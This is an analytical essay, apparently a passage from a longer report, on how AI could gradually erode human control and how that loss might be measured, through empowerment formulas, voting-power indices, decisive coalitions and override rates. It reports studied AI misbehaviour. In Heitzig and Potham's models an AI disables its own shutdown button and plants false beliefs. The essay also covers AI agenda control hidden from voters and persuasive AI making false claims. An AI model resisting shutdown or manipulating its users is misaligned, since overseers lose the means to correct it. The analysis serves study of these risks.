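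He also wants a law or an industry norm requiring AI companies to let outsiders retrain their models in depth. Many firms could then sell different versions of the same model and compete over which was most loyal to its user. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds another reason for optimism: a gradual process gives people time to understand it and to use powerful AI against it.

Greenblatt doubts that all humans would be disempowered, but he finds it quite plausible that power would become concentrated in a smaller group, which could leave most people without control.

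### Copying a rival's strategy

The claim that an AI representative could compete on equal terms with other AI systems goes back to Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose an unaligned AI, with goals of its own, controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. If the unaligned AI grows rich by building factories, an aligned AI can build the same kind of factories and pay the profits to a human. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each as rich as the unaligned AI, and all 100 players have equally good strategies available, each player should end up with about 1% of the influence over the future, leaving humans as a whole with about 99%.

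Christiano requires the influence to be flexible, so that people can decide later how to use it, but doesn't require them to understand how their AI systems acquired it. This is latent control on a very large scale, in which the AI systems preserve that influence until people decide.

Christiano thinks the assumption is close enough to true to be a sensible starting point, though not strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. For instance, a group with 1% of the resources could threaten to destroy the world unless it received half of everything, and the majority would gain nothing by copying the threat. People also spend money on things other than influence. If the unaligned AI devoted all its resources to gaining influence and humans devoted a tenth of theirs, its share would rise from 1% to nearly 10%. Christiano replies that a majority need not copy every strategy, since it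 can also tax a minority or stop it.

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, argued that an AI that defers to its user is held back by the user's mistakes, which rival systems will exploit. He added that a user who can't understand a subtle strategy can't order an AI to copy it. Christiano replied that the user would tell the AI to make money and keep the user in control of the company and its profits, rather than give it a narrow order such as starting a car company. This keeps the AI competitive by moving almost every decision from the user to the AI. Whether the user is still in control then depends on whether they could take those decisions back, and the company's profits don't show whether they could.

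Strategy-stealing also protects only the influence people already have, and only some kinds of it. An AI can manage a shareholder's investments as well as anyone's, but it can't do much for a worker whose influence came from being able to strike, once employers no longer need the work. One critic of Greenblatt's post asked what an AI representative could do for a low-paid worker "hopelessly outclassed by robots", who has nothing left to bargain with. If the worker still has a vote, the AI can help them use it well and find others in the same position, but the worker's whole influence then depends on the vote continuing to count.

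### Kulveit's reply

Jan Kulveit, lead author of the gradual disempowerment paper, responded to the proposal on 4 June 2025 in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment*. He agrees that representatives would help at the margin, and he and his co-authors had recommended developing them. But he points out that companies and states pursue goals too. He imagines, purely for illustration, that individual humans have 60% of the world's agency, companies 20% and states 20%. He argues that if companies and states also get AI representatives, they can pay for better ones than individuals can, and that anyone who assumes they won't get them has to explain what would prevent it.

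Large companies can already hire better lawyers than their customers can, so a defender of the proposal could say the imbalance isn't new. Kulveit thinks AI would make it worse. Today a company's case may be no cleverer than the best person working on it, so a talented opponent has a chance. Once both sides rely on AI, the company can buy far more computation, and Kulveit expects his own cheap model would lose. He admits this isn't certain. Researchers lack a good theory of how differences in intelligence affect bargaining, and his group cut its experiments on the subject almost to nothing for lack of money.

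He thinks giving everyone equally capable systems wouldn't be enough either. A company can design its AI systems to share information and work towards one goal, but systems loyal to a million customers must reconcile a million sets of goals. A commenter objected that AI representatives should be far better than human negotiators at coordinating, at least when their users share values. That seems right, and it could make a customer boycott much easier to organise than it is today. The company still has an advantage, because it can act without organising anyone first.

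Kulveit concludes that people also need "something like a state, aligned with empowering its citizens". Another commenter suggested that the government could assign every citizen an equally powerful AI, and that these AIs could debate under fixed rules in a parliament as large as the population. This would prevent rich people from buying better representation, but everyone's representative would depend on the government. A critic of Greenblatt's post pointed out that a government could impose the reasonable-sounding requirement that each system put the law before its user, and then rewrite the law.

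Greenblatt and Kulveit also have a more basic disagreement about who runs institutions now. Greenblatt expects people to control organisations explicitly and to vote for changes when things go badly. In their earlier discussion, Kulveit said that chief executives and prime ministers often serve the institutions they nominally lead, in exchange for money and status. He also doubted that people could always use good advice. He imagined a wise and honest AI telling its user that the country needed sweeping political reform, then declining to help further because the next steps might be illegal.

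### Does staying in charge cost something once or every year?

Another participant in that discussion imagined two groups competing, with only the stronger surviving. One group tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible. The other gives the same order but adds that its humans must stay in charge. The participant predicted that the first group would win and that its humans would lose all their power.

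Greenblatt replied that an AI could seek power just as effectively for people who remained in charge. Keeping them alive would be cheap, since feeding everyone costs about 1% of world output. The main expense would be making sure the AI was aligned in the first place. He thought the main question was whether human control has a one-time cost or an ongoing one.

Over time, human control reduces a group's share of resources much more if it slows growth than if it requires a one-time sacrifice. Suppose two groups start out equal and one gives up 10% of its resources to stay in control. It then has 47% of their combined resources and keeps that share as long as both grow at the same rate. If human control instead slows its growth from 30% a year to 27%, it will have about half as much as its rival after 30 years and less than a tenth of the combined total after a century.

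Which of these is closer to the truth depends on what staying in charge involves. People who review every decision continually slow their AI down. People who let AI make the decisions and only choose how to spend the profits slow it down very little, and Greenblatt is comfortable with that arrangement. Human control may therefore slow AI down least when people delegate the most, which is also when it is least clear that they have control at all.

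### From using a tool to handing over the job

Suppose a retired teacher owns shares in 40 companies, and each asks its shareholders to vote on about 15 proposals a year. Spending ten minutes on each of the 600 votes would take her 100 hours, so she uses AI.

| What the AI does | Can she understand the decision? | Can she refuse? | Can she replace the AI? | Can she want something it didn't suggest? |
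|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool:** finds the figures she asks for | Yes, because she makes it herself | Yes | Easily | Yes, she starts from her own question |
| **Advice:** recommends a vote and gives reasons | Mostly, if those are the real reasons | Yes, but she may have to do her own research | Yes, if she can find an independent advisor | Yes, though the advice affects what occurs to her |
| **Approval:** fills in all 600 votes for her to confirm | Only the few she checks | Yes, if she has time to work out an alternative | With some trouble, because it holds her records | Only if she can edit the votes |
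| **Standing delegation:** votes for years on the instruction "protect my savings" | Only the overall results | Only by withdrawing the instruction, often after the vote | With difficulty, if it also runs her accounts | Only if she reviews the instruction |

The teacher can judge her AI by its results without understanding everything it does, if she knows what a bad result looks like and finds out soon enough to act. Similarly, patients can't follow most of what a surgeon does, but they can usually tell whether they have recovered.

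The right to refuse an AI system's proposals gives people less control than it seems to. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed why in 1978 with a model of public spending in which one side makes proposals and the other can only accept or reject them. Suppose a city council wants to spend £40 million on roads. An AI system drafts the budget, and if the council rejects the draft, last year's figure of £10 million stays in force. The council prefers whichever figure is closer to £40 million, so it will accept anything up to £70 million. If the company that trained the system wants more spent on roads, the system can propose £69 million and the council will agree. In general, a council that wants x and falls back on a smaller amount s will accept anything up to 2x − s. If the fallback were zero, the limit would rise to £80 million, so the worse the fallback is for the council, the further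 the system can push spending above what the council wants.

An aligned system would propose 40. But if the system turns out not to be aligned, a council that can only vote yes or no has no protection, because every budget it receives will look better than the result of rejecting it. The right to amend the budget solves this problem, because the council can write in 40 itself. Whether the council can get something it wants that the AI didn't suggest is therefore a better sign of control than whether it can refuse.

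Replacing a disloyal AI advisor helps only if the new one doesn't have the same faults. Greenblatt's plan for competing versions of each model would make switching easier, but versions built on the same underlying model might share its hidden faults.

Moving down the table doesn't always mean losing control. Someone who gives a delegate a clear instruction, checks the results every year and could dismiss it tomorrow may have more control than someone who approves 600 votes with one click. Delegation is a means of steering like any other as long as people could find out roughly what their AI systems are doing and substitute their own aims without unbearable hardship. A society in which most people only click "approve", with no practical way to propose anything else, would count as structurally misaligned under the control-based definition even if a human had signed every decision.

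### Lawyers, ministers and members of parliament

People have always steered through others, so delegation alone doesn't end human control. A member of the US House of Representatives represents about 760,000 people and couldn't consult them all about a single vote. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a member of Parliament owed them his judgement and would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinion. Voters in such a system delegate a great deal but keep the power to replace their representatives.

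AI delegates could divide work with the people they serve the way lawyers do with their clients. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, the client decides whether to settle a civil case and how to plead in a criminal one, while the lawyer handles most of the tactics. Clients can thus decide what they want and how much they are willing to risk without having to learn the law of evidence.

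Ministers' reliance on civil servants is a less encouraging precedent. Ministers approve many papers they have no time to study, and officials decide which options go into them. Max Weber observed that a politician facing trained officials is like an amateur facing experts. Ministers cope partly because they can get a second opinion from academics, journalists or people who lost out under the official policy.

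Second opinions would be worth much less if everyone consulted copies of the same few models. Human delegates sometimes resign or talk to the press when an institution does something they can't accept, and they have to live under the laws they help to make. Neither is automatically true of AI delegates, though developers might build in something similar.

AI delegates would also have advantages, since an AI could represent one person instead of 760,000 constituents and ask what that person thought before every vote. Voters could test an AI on thousands of hypothetical bills before choosing it, which they can't do with a candidate, but the test would only be informative if the AI behaved the same way when it wasn't being tested. Even a mediocre AI delegate might be an improvement for someone who has never been able to afford a lawyer or get a politician to return a call.

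### Who decides what the user wants?

All of this assumes that users have wants of their own, which their AI systems then serve. Kulveit's second reason for scepticism is that economic solutions to disempowerment ignore where those wants come from. He returned to this point in February 2026 in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*. Economists usually treat preferences as fairly stable and leave their origins to other fields, but Kulveit argues that many human preferences come from culture, and that the usual assumptions may fail once AI is highly advanced. If AI systems come to produce much of the culture, a perfectly loyal delegate could be pursuing wants that other AI systems had instilled in its user.

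Christiano had included a similar danger in his list of eleven. If an AI's goal is "whatever Paul wants", a rival can redirect the AI by changing Paul's mind. Paul could protect himself by talking to hardly anyone, but few people would accept that. Some ideas may also be easier to argue for than others, which would give their supporters a strategy that others couldn't copy.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how easily AI can change people's minds. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, then exchanged messages, typically for 14 minutes, with a human or an AI system trying to persuade them. They weren't told which it was. They then rated the policy again, and the researchers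 compared the change with that of participants who had chatted about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | Additional points for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Random members of the public** | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| **Professional canvassers** | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| **Best performers in a persuasion tournament** | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| **Elite debaters** | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| **Elite debaters after coaching** | 9.7 | 4.1 |

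The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to rule out chance.

AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, it made 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

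In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

These results don't show that AI can permanently change political views. When the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments, typically ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and people may be harder to persuade when they can simply close the window. But a personal advisor might talk to its user every day for years, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound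 the effect.

A personal advisor would also know its user very well, but it isn't clear how much more persuasive that would make it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting evidence. Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages tailored to someone's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while Hackenburg and colleagues found only small effects in 2025.

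AI advisors may shift users' opinions even when users haven't asked for an opinion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society, some of them with a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Those who used the assistant were more likely to argue for that side and then to agree with it in a survey, and most didn't notice that the assistant was biased. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter and colleagues (2024) asked 935 registered US voters to discuss the presidential candidates with chatbots. The chatbots weren't told to persuade anyone but leaned towards Joe Biden, and about a fifth of Donald Trump's supporters became less supportive of him. The models in both experiments are old now, and a shift of opinion isn't always a loss of control, because people also change their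 minds when they learn something.

An aligned advisor could be a good defence against persuasion by others. It could check 37 claims as quickly as another system could make them, which no human reader can do. But its user would then rely on the advisor, and on whoever trained it, for accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues note that developers could gain a lot of leverage by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models. A speed limit on AI conversations would reduce AI's persuasive advantage, but it would also make advisors much less useful.

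### Machines that help groups decide

Researchers have also used AI to help groups work out what they want. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described the Habermas Machine, which mediates between members of a small group. Each member writes down an opinion on a political question. One language model drafts group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system chooses which statements to show by applying a voting rule to the predicted rankings. The members then criticise the leading statement, and the system revises it.

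More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points on average. The revised statements also gave weight to minority objections. The preference for the machine's statements is modest, but a machine can mediate thousands of groups at once, and human mediators are scarce.

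The members of these groups had more control than the teacher who approves 600 votes, because they supplied the initial opinions and could criticise the draft. But they still chose among statements the system had selected. If the system's owner had trained it to leave out a certain kind of compromise, the members would have had no way of knowing, and might have been pleased with how much they agreed. Letting them add their own statements to the ranking would make such an omission easier to catch.

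## How could steering capacity be expressed as a quantity?

A government that wanted to protect its citizens' steering capacity would first need to know whether it was falling, but there is no agreed unit for measuring it. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) point out in the RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking how AI erodes human decision-making. Researchers have mostly adapted ideas from older fields. They use information theory to count the outcomes people can bring about, methods from the study of elections to calculate how often one vote matters, and social choice theory (the mathematics of group decisions) to describe which groups can get what they want.

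### Counting the outcomes people can bring about

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed measuring an agent's influence by what they called its empowerment. This is the channel capacity from the agent's actions to the later state of the world, or the most information that its actions could carry into the future:

E = max over p(a) of [H(S) − H(S | A)]

A is the action, S is the later state, and H is uncertainty in bits. The bracketed term is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later state. The maximum is over p(a), the probabilities with which the agent picks each action.

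An electorate choosing between four policies has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment if each policy leads to a different outcome. It has 1 bit if the four policies lead to only two different outcomes. It has 0 bits if every party would hand the budget to the same AI system, which would spend the money the same way whoever won.

Unreliable institutions lower the score. If there are two policies, and officials carry out the chosen one 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time, the score is about 0.53 bits. If they carry out the chosen one only 50% of the time, the score is zero. Officials who always did the opposite of what voters chose would bring the score back to a full bit, because voters could get either policy by voting for the other one.

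Empowerment measures how much an agent could affect the world, whether or not it ever takes the actions that would achieve the maximum effect (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013, *Empowerment*). A contented electorate that never changes anything can therefore score as highly as one that often makes changes.

The formula was designed for a single agent, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that it doesn't extend directly to several agents who affect one another. Treating an electorate as one agent assumes that its members have already agreed on what to choose, so a country in permanent deadlock would still score 2 bits, even though it couldn't use them.

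Useless options can also inflate empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person who may have any of four goals and has three turns to act. An AI assistant can set up the person's controls in two ways. In the first, the controls only let the person reach one of the four goals. The person can do this on any of the three turns or not at all, which gives 13 distinguishable histories, or about 3.7 bits. In the second, the goals are blocked, but on each turn the person can flip one of seven switches or leave them alone. This gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the second setup, even though the switches don't help with any goal the person might have.

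A government could inflate its score for steering capacity by letting citizens vote every week on the colour of the buses while an AI system set the budget. To prevent this, whoever calculates the score has to decide which outcomes are important enough to count, and people will disagree about that.

### Counting goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a person's power by roughly how many different goals the person could achieve. For each possible goal g, they estimate C(g), the probability that the person would reach it if they tried. A later version discounts this probability for delay. They then combine the goals:

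I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1 so that reliable choices count for more than unreliable ones, and the suggested value is 2. With ζ = 2, voters who can achieve any of four outcomes with certainty have 2 bits, the same as empowerment. If they succeed 90% of the time, they have about 1.7 bits. If they succeed half the time, they have 0 bits, because 4 × 0.5² is 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0.

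C(g) depends on what people would actually do, including their mistakes, so adding options can reduce their power. Heitzig and Potham (2026) calculate in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that the best menu has about six options for someone who picks the option they want seven times as often as any particular other option. That person has about 1 bit of power with six options but about −1.2 bits with a hundred, because they would then usually pick a wrong one. A ballot with a hundred questions might weaken voters in the same way.

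Adding up everyone's power would let a few very powerful people make up for millions who had none. Heitzig and Potham prevent this by combining individual scores as follows:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum is over everyone in the society, and ξ sets how much weight the formula gives to the people with the least power. With ξ = 1, the country of ten million run by twelve owners scores about −23.3 if everyone else has 0 bits. Raising the owners' power from nothing to infinity adds about two millionths of a bit to the score. Giving each of the other residents one bit, which is a sure choice between two outcomes, adds a full bit.

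But the residents have 0 bits only if the goals are public ones, such as changing the law. If the list includes living by the sea or learning the piano, people with comfortable incomes have plenty of power and the country scores well, so the result depends largely on which goals are listed. Heitzig and Potham's main formulas also add up what people can achieve individually. In a footnote, they suggest calculating a group's power from its collective goals, which would be closer to steering capacity.

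They then use the score as an objective. Their AI tends to choose actions that raise a long-term version of P, which gives extra weight to periods and possible futures in which people have little power. It doesn't try to learn what anyone wants. In simple models, this AI would usually let people pause it but would usually disable the button that destroys it, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. They add that it might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped those people reach their goals. This is alarming under the control-based definition, because people would score highly on power while being unable to get rid of the AI that gave it to them.

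### When one person's gain is another's loss

Most work on AI assistants and empowerment considers one assistant and one user. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander. They generated 400 small grid worlds in which a user and a bystander walk to randomly placed goals and an AI assistant moves boxes out of the user's way. They measured the harm to the bystander as:

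D = (bystander's empowerment with a randomly acting assistant) − (bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant)

The assistant's objective did not include the bystander. When the assistant was trained to maximise the user's empowerment, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 56% of the worlds, depending on what the assistant could do. When it was trained to work out the user's goal and help with that, the range was 49% to 96%. The highest figure came from an assistant that could also freeze the bystander for three turns. In one world, the assistant moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there.

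Training an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 worlds where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals.

These are toy worlds, and the figures could change if the baseline were something other than a randomly acting assistant. But the experiment shows a problem with judging a society by how much each person's AI helps that person. Everyone is a bystander to everyone else's assistant, so each person could be worse off without their own assistant even if everyone would have more influence in a world with no assistants.

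### Measuring control from records

Most of these formulas need a model of everything people could do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a quantity that an auditor can estimate from records of what people wanted and what they got. They call it a lower limit on "goal revelation", meaning how much an observer could learn about people's goals by watching what happens:

R ≥ p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

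Here p is the share of cases in which people got what they wanted, and q is the share in which they would have got it by chance.

If residents ask a city's AI system for each of four services equally often, and each request results in exactly one of them, then q is 25%.

| Residents get what they asked for | Lower limit on goal revelation |
|---|---|
| **90% of the time** | 1.37 bits |
| **40% of the time** | 0.08 bits |
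| **25% of the time** | 0 bits |
| **Never** | 0.42 bits |

The last row is correct, though it looks wrong. If residents never receive the service they asked for, an observer can use each outcome to rule out one request, and so learns something about what residents wanted. An auditor therefore has to check that p is above q before treating a high figure as a good sign.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the figure for monitoring but warn against training an AI on it, because rewarding a system for its score makes the score unreliable. The city could also raise p by persuading residents to ask for whatever it already planned to provide. People who get good service from a system don't necessarily have any power to change how it works.

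### How often does one vote matter?

In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf popularised a measure of voting power that the psychiatrist and mathematician Lionel Penrose had introduced in 1946. A voter's Banzhaf index is the share of all possible combinations of other people's votes in which that voter's own vote would decide the result:

β = (combinations in which the voter is decisive) / (all combinations of the other votes)

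On a five-member board that needs three votes to pass a motion, a member decides the result when exactly two of the other four vote yes. This happens in 6 of the 16 possible combinations of their votes, so each member's index is 0.375.

If AI systems take two seats and always vote together, each of the three humans votes alongside the bloc and two other humans, whose votes can combine in 8 ways. A human is decisive in 2 of these, when the bloc votes yes and both other humans vote no, or the reverse, so each human's index is 0.25. If the bloc has three seats, it wins every vote and the humans' index is 0.

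The sociologist James Coleman, in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), distinguished members' power over a group from the group's power to act. One can express a group's power to act as the share of all possible combinations of votes that pass a motion. The table adds a third figure, the share of possible combinations of human votes that would pass a motion if the AI systems opposed it.

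| Seats held by AI | Each human's Banzhaf index | Board's power to act | Humans' power to act against the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **One** | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| **Two, voting together** | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| **Three, voting together** | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The board acts just as readily when its humans have no influence as when they have all of it. A society could likewise remain decisive and well organised while the humans in it lost their influence. The Banzhaf index can also miss a loss of human influence. It stays the same when the first AI system replaces a human, because one independent member has replaced another, but the remaining humans now find it harder to pass anything the AI opposes.

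The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, as if people voted by tossing coins, and this assumption produces extreme results in large electorates. With seven million independent voters, a single voter would decide about one election in 3,300. Adding 10,000 copies of an AI system that all vote the same way would reduce this to about one in four million. Coin-tossing voters nearly always split almost evenly, so even a small bloc usually decides the result. Real voters often agree, and a united majority of several million would easily outvote the copies. The index would also give the same score if the copies were replaced by 10,000 loyal members of a human party.

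Coleman warned that analysing the power that rules give people can't be used to predict their behaviour. People can therefore easily be made to appear to have voting power they lack. A company could fill all five seats with humans, each with an official index of 0.375. If three of them always followed the same AI advisor, that advisor would control a majority of the votes and the other two members would have an actual index of 0.

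### Which groups can get their way?

A coalition is decisive if it can get its way regardless of what everyone else wants. The economist Kenneth Arrow used this idea in his work on voting, and Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Arrow's Decisive Coalitions*, study degrees of decisiveness. For example, a group might be able to get its way on some choices but not others. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would make it no longer decisive.

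Moon and Boudreaux use these coalitions to track human agency with three metrics:

- how the decisive coalitions are distributed
- how large the minimal coalitions are
- who belongs to them.

The five-seat board has ten minimal coalitions when every member is human, one for each group of three. With one AI member, four of the ten contain only humans. If two AI systems vote as a bloc, there are four minimal coalitions, and only one is entirely human. If three do so, the bloc is the only minimal coalition. The metric based on who belongs to the coalitions therefore changes when the first AI system takes a seat, while the Banzhaf index does not.

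Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which AI could reduce human agency. The first is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer humans take part in decisions. If the board shrank from five humans to three, two people could decide everything. The second is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power, as they do on the board. The third is AI agenda control, in which humans keep all the votes but AI systems influence which options reach them.

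An AI system can control an agenda without hiding anything. Suppose a third of voters rank three plans in the order A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. If the voters follow their preferences, a system that schedules the votes can choose the winner. To get A, it puts B against C first, and then the winner, B, against A. It could get B or C by changing the order.

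Coalition counts wouldn't reveal agenda control, because any two-thirds of the voters still get their way in every vote they hold. An auditor would also have to count the options and orders of voting that nobody was offered. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this mechanism the most subtle of the three and says it would be practically invisible, since people wouldn't know about the options an AI left out.

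The model's end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. The three-seat AI bloc fits this description, but so do a human dictator and a club that requires unanimity, where the only minimal coalition is the whole membership. The end state means that humanity has lost control only if the coalition consists of AI systems, so counting coalitions isn't enough without knowing who is in them.

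Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions, at least in areas such as government, the military and critical infrastructure. On a company board of four humans and three AI systems that needs five votes to act, for example, every decisive coalition contains at least two humans, but it also contains at least one AI system, so neither group can act alone. The humans can block changes, which protects them while humans run the company, but if AI already runs it, they need at least one AI vote to take it back. A society has steering capacity only if some coalition made up entirely of humans can change its course, and a rule about human presence doesn't guarantee that such a coalition exists.

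### Simpler indicators

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for each system in their argument. For the economy, they suggest separating AI's share of national income from the shares that go to human labour and capital. For culture, one could measure how much widely consumed content comes mainly from AI. For the state, they suggest tracking AI's role in courts and policymaking, as well as the complexity of legislation, which might show whether people can still understand their own laws.

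These indicators are much easier to collect than bits of empowerment, but they measure how much people use AI rather than how much control they have. The online post *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposed metrics don't distinguish empowering uses from disempowering ones. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, they may be more capable than ever. It suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a given job. Organisations could also manipulate the indicators, for instance by having a human sign everything an AI wrote.

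RAND's interview suggests indicators tied more closely to decisions: how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether an AI's authority covers one task or many. Boudreaux cares most about the trend in these figures, because each act of delegation may be sensible by itself. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

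Override rates are hard to interpret on their own. If reviewers rejected 8% of an AI's recommendations last year and 1% this year, the AI may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking. Airports deal with a similar problem by showing fake images of weapons to the staff who X-ray luggage. An auditor could plant wrong recommendations in the same way. If the reviewers catch 90 of 100, the AI has probably improved, but if they catch five, they're just clicking "approve". The auditor would need to choose the errors, because a company that wanted its override rate to look healthy could have its AI make obvious mistakes for reviewers to correct.

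### Influence now and the chance of losing it for good

All these measures describe a society at one moment or over a limited period. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses two quantities to separate how much influence people have at a given time from whether they will lose it permanently. H_agency(t) runs from 0, when people have no meaningful influence at time t, to 1, when they have strong influence. Q_agency is the probability that people will avoid permanently losing their agency, given that a specified hazardous process involving AI takes place, so the probability of permanent loss under that process is 1 − Q_agency.

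H and Q can move in opposite directions. A country that hands most of its administration to AI for a year, but keeps trained staff and a working plan for taking it back, might have an H of 0.3 and a Q of 0.95. Another country might still make nearly all decisions itself, with an H of 0.9, but be about to sign a contract it could never leave, giving it a Q of 0.5. Judged only by present influence, the first country would look like the greater concern, even though the second has the lower Q.

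Neither H nor Q comes with a method for calculating it. Sienicki and Sienicki say that the scale for H isn't calibrated and leaves open how influence is distributed, so the twelve owners' country might score high or low. Q depends on the process an assessor considers, the period covered and what counts as permanent. A government could report a reassuring Q by considering only a mild process. Even an honest low estimate wouldn't prove that a permanent loss had already happened.

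### What about the cost?

The control-based definition leaves six parameters unspecified: people P, means M, features F, reliability r, time t and cost c. Each measure specifies some of them, often implicitly.

| Measure | People (P) | Means (M) | Features (F) | Reliability and time (r, t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Empowerment** | One person, or a group treated as one | Every action in the model | Every outcome the model distinguishes | Noise lowers the score, and the modeller sets the time |
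| **Goal-based power** | Each person separately | What people would really do, mistakes included | A list of possible goals | Chance of success, with a discount for delay |
| **Banzhaf index** | Each voter | Voting | Whatever comes to a vote | How often one vote decides, with no time limit |
| **Decisive coalitions** | Any group that can get its way | Whatever the decision rules allow | Choices covered by the rules | Certain success, with no time limit |
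| **Override rate** | People who review an AI's recommendations | Rejecting a recommendation | Decisions sent for review | No reliability, and the time is however long reviewers have |

The table has no column for cost because none of these measures includes a limit on it. Yet high costs may be the most likely reason for people to leave an AI system in charge when they could still remove it. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) measures physical agents' empowerment per joule of energy. But dividing voters' empowerment by the cost of their choices would be a mistake, because a nearly free choice between two bus colours would score better than an expensive choice between two constitutions.

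It would be better to set a limit on cost and count only what people can achieve within it. Suppose an electorate can choose between four policies, but two of them require switching off the AI systems that run the ports, at a cost of a tenth of national income. With no limit on cost, voters have 2 bits of empowerment. If they would accept losing at most a twentieth of national income, only two policies remain and they have 1 bit.

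Repeating this calculation every year with several cost limits would reveal a gradual loss of control earlier than any single figure. As the country came to depend on the systems, voters would first lose the easy options, then those that involved real hardship. Without a cost limit, their score would stay at 2 bits until nobody could switch the systems off at all.

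## How much have humans steered, and is their influence falling?

Some people answer warnings about losing control by saying that humanity never had any control to lose. Chin and colleagues attribute this objection to Lee (2021).

Humans have never fully controlled their societies, but AI could still take away the control they do have. The argument that there is no control to lose works only if humans have never had any, and every case in which people set out to change something and succeeded counts against that. Chin and colleagues treat control as a matter of degree. Someone could still make the weaker objection that humans may have had so little control that losing it would hardly matter.

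The control-based definition applies when people can "no longer" change their society, so strictly speaking it exempts a kingdom whose peasants never had any say. If that seems too lenient, the definition could require only that people can't steer, whether or not they once could. But then most societies before the twentieth century would count as misaligned, at least if P is the majority, and AI would threaten to return democracies to that earlier condition.

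### Can governments steer at all?

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann doubted that anyone could steer a modern society. He described it as a set of systems, such as politics, the economy, law and science. None of them stands above the rest, and each responds only in its own terms. The economy deals in payments, for example, and the law in what is legal or illegal. On this view, a government that tries to change the economy changes only politics, and companies then react to the new policy as they would to any other cost or opportunity.

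Tobacco taxes fit this description quite well. A government can't order people to want fewer cigarettes, but it can raise the price with a tax. Although some smokers will respond by buying smuggled cigarettes, in rich countries a 10% rise in price typically reduces consumption by about 4%. A government that knows this can steer how much people smoke.

Mayntz and Scharpf (2005) replied to Luhmann in a lecture, *Politische Steuerung* ("political steering"). German social scientists originally adopted *Steuerung* as a translation of the English "control". Mayntz and Scharpf accept that national governments can't steer their economies as precisely as they could a few decades earlier. But they mainly blame political decisions that allowed and encouraged business to outgrow national borders, and don't think the economy was closed to politics by nature.

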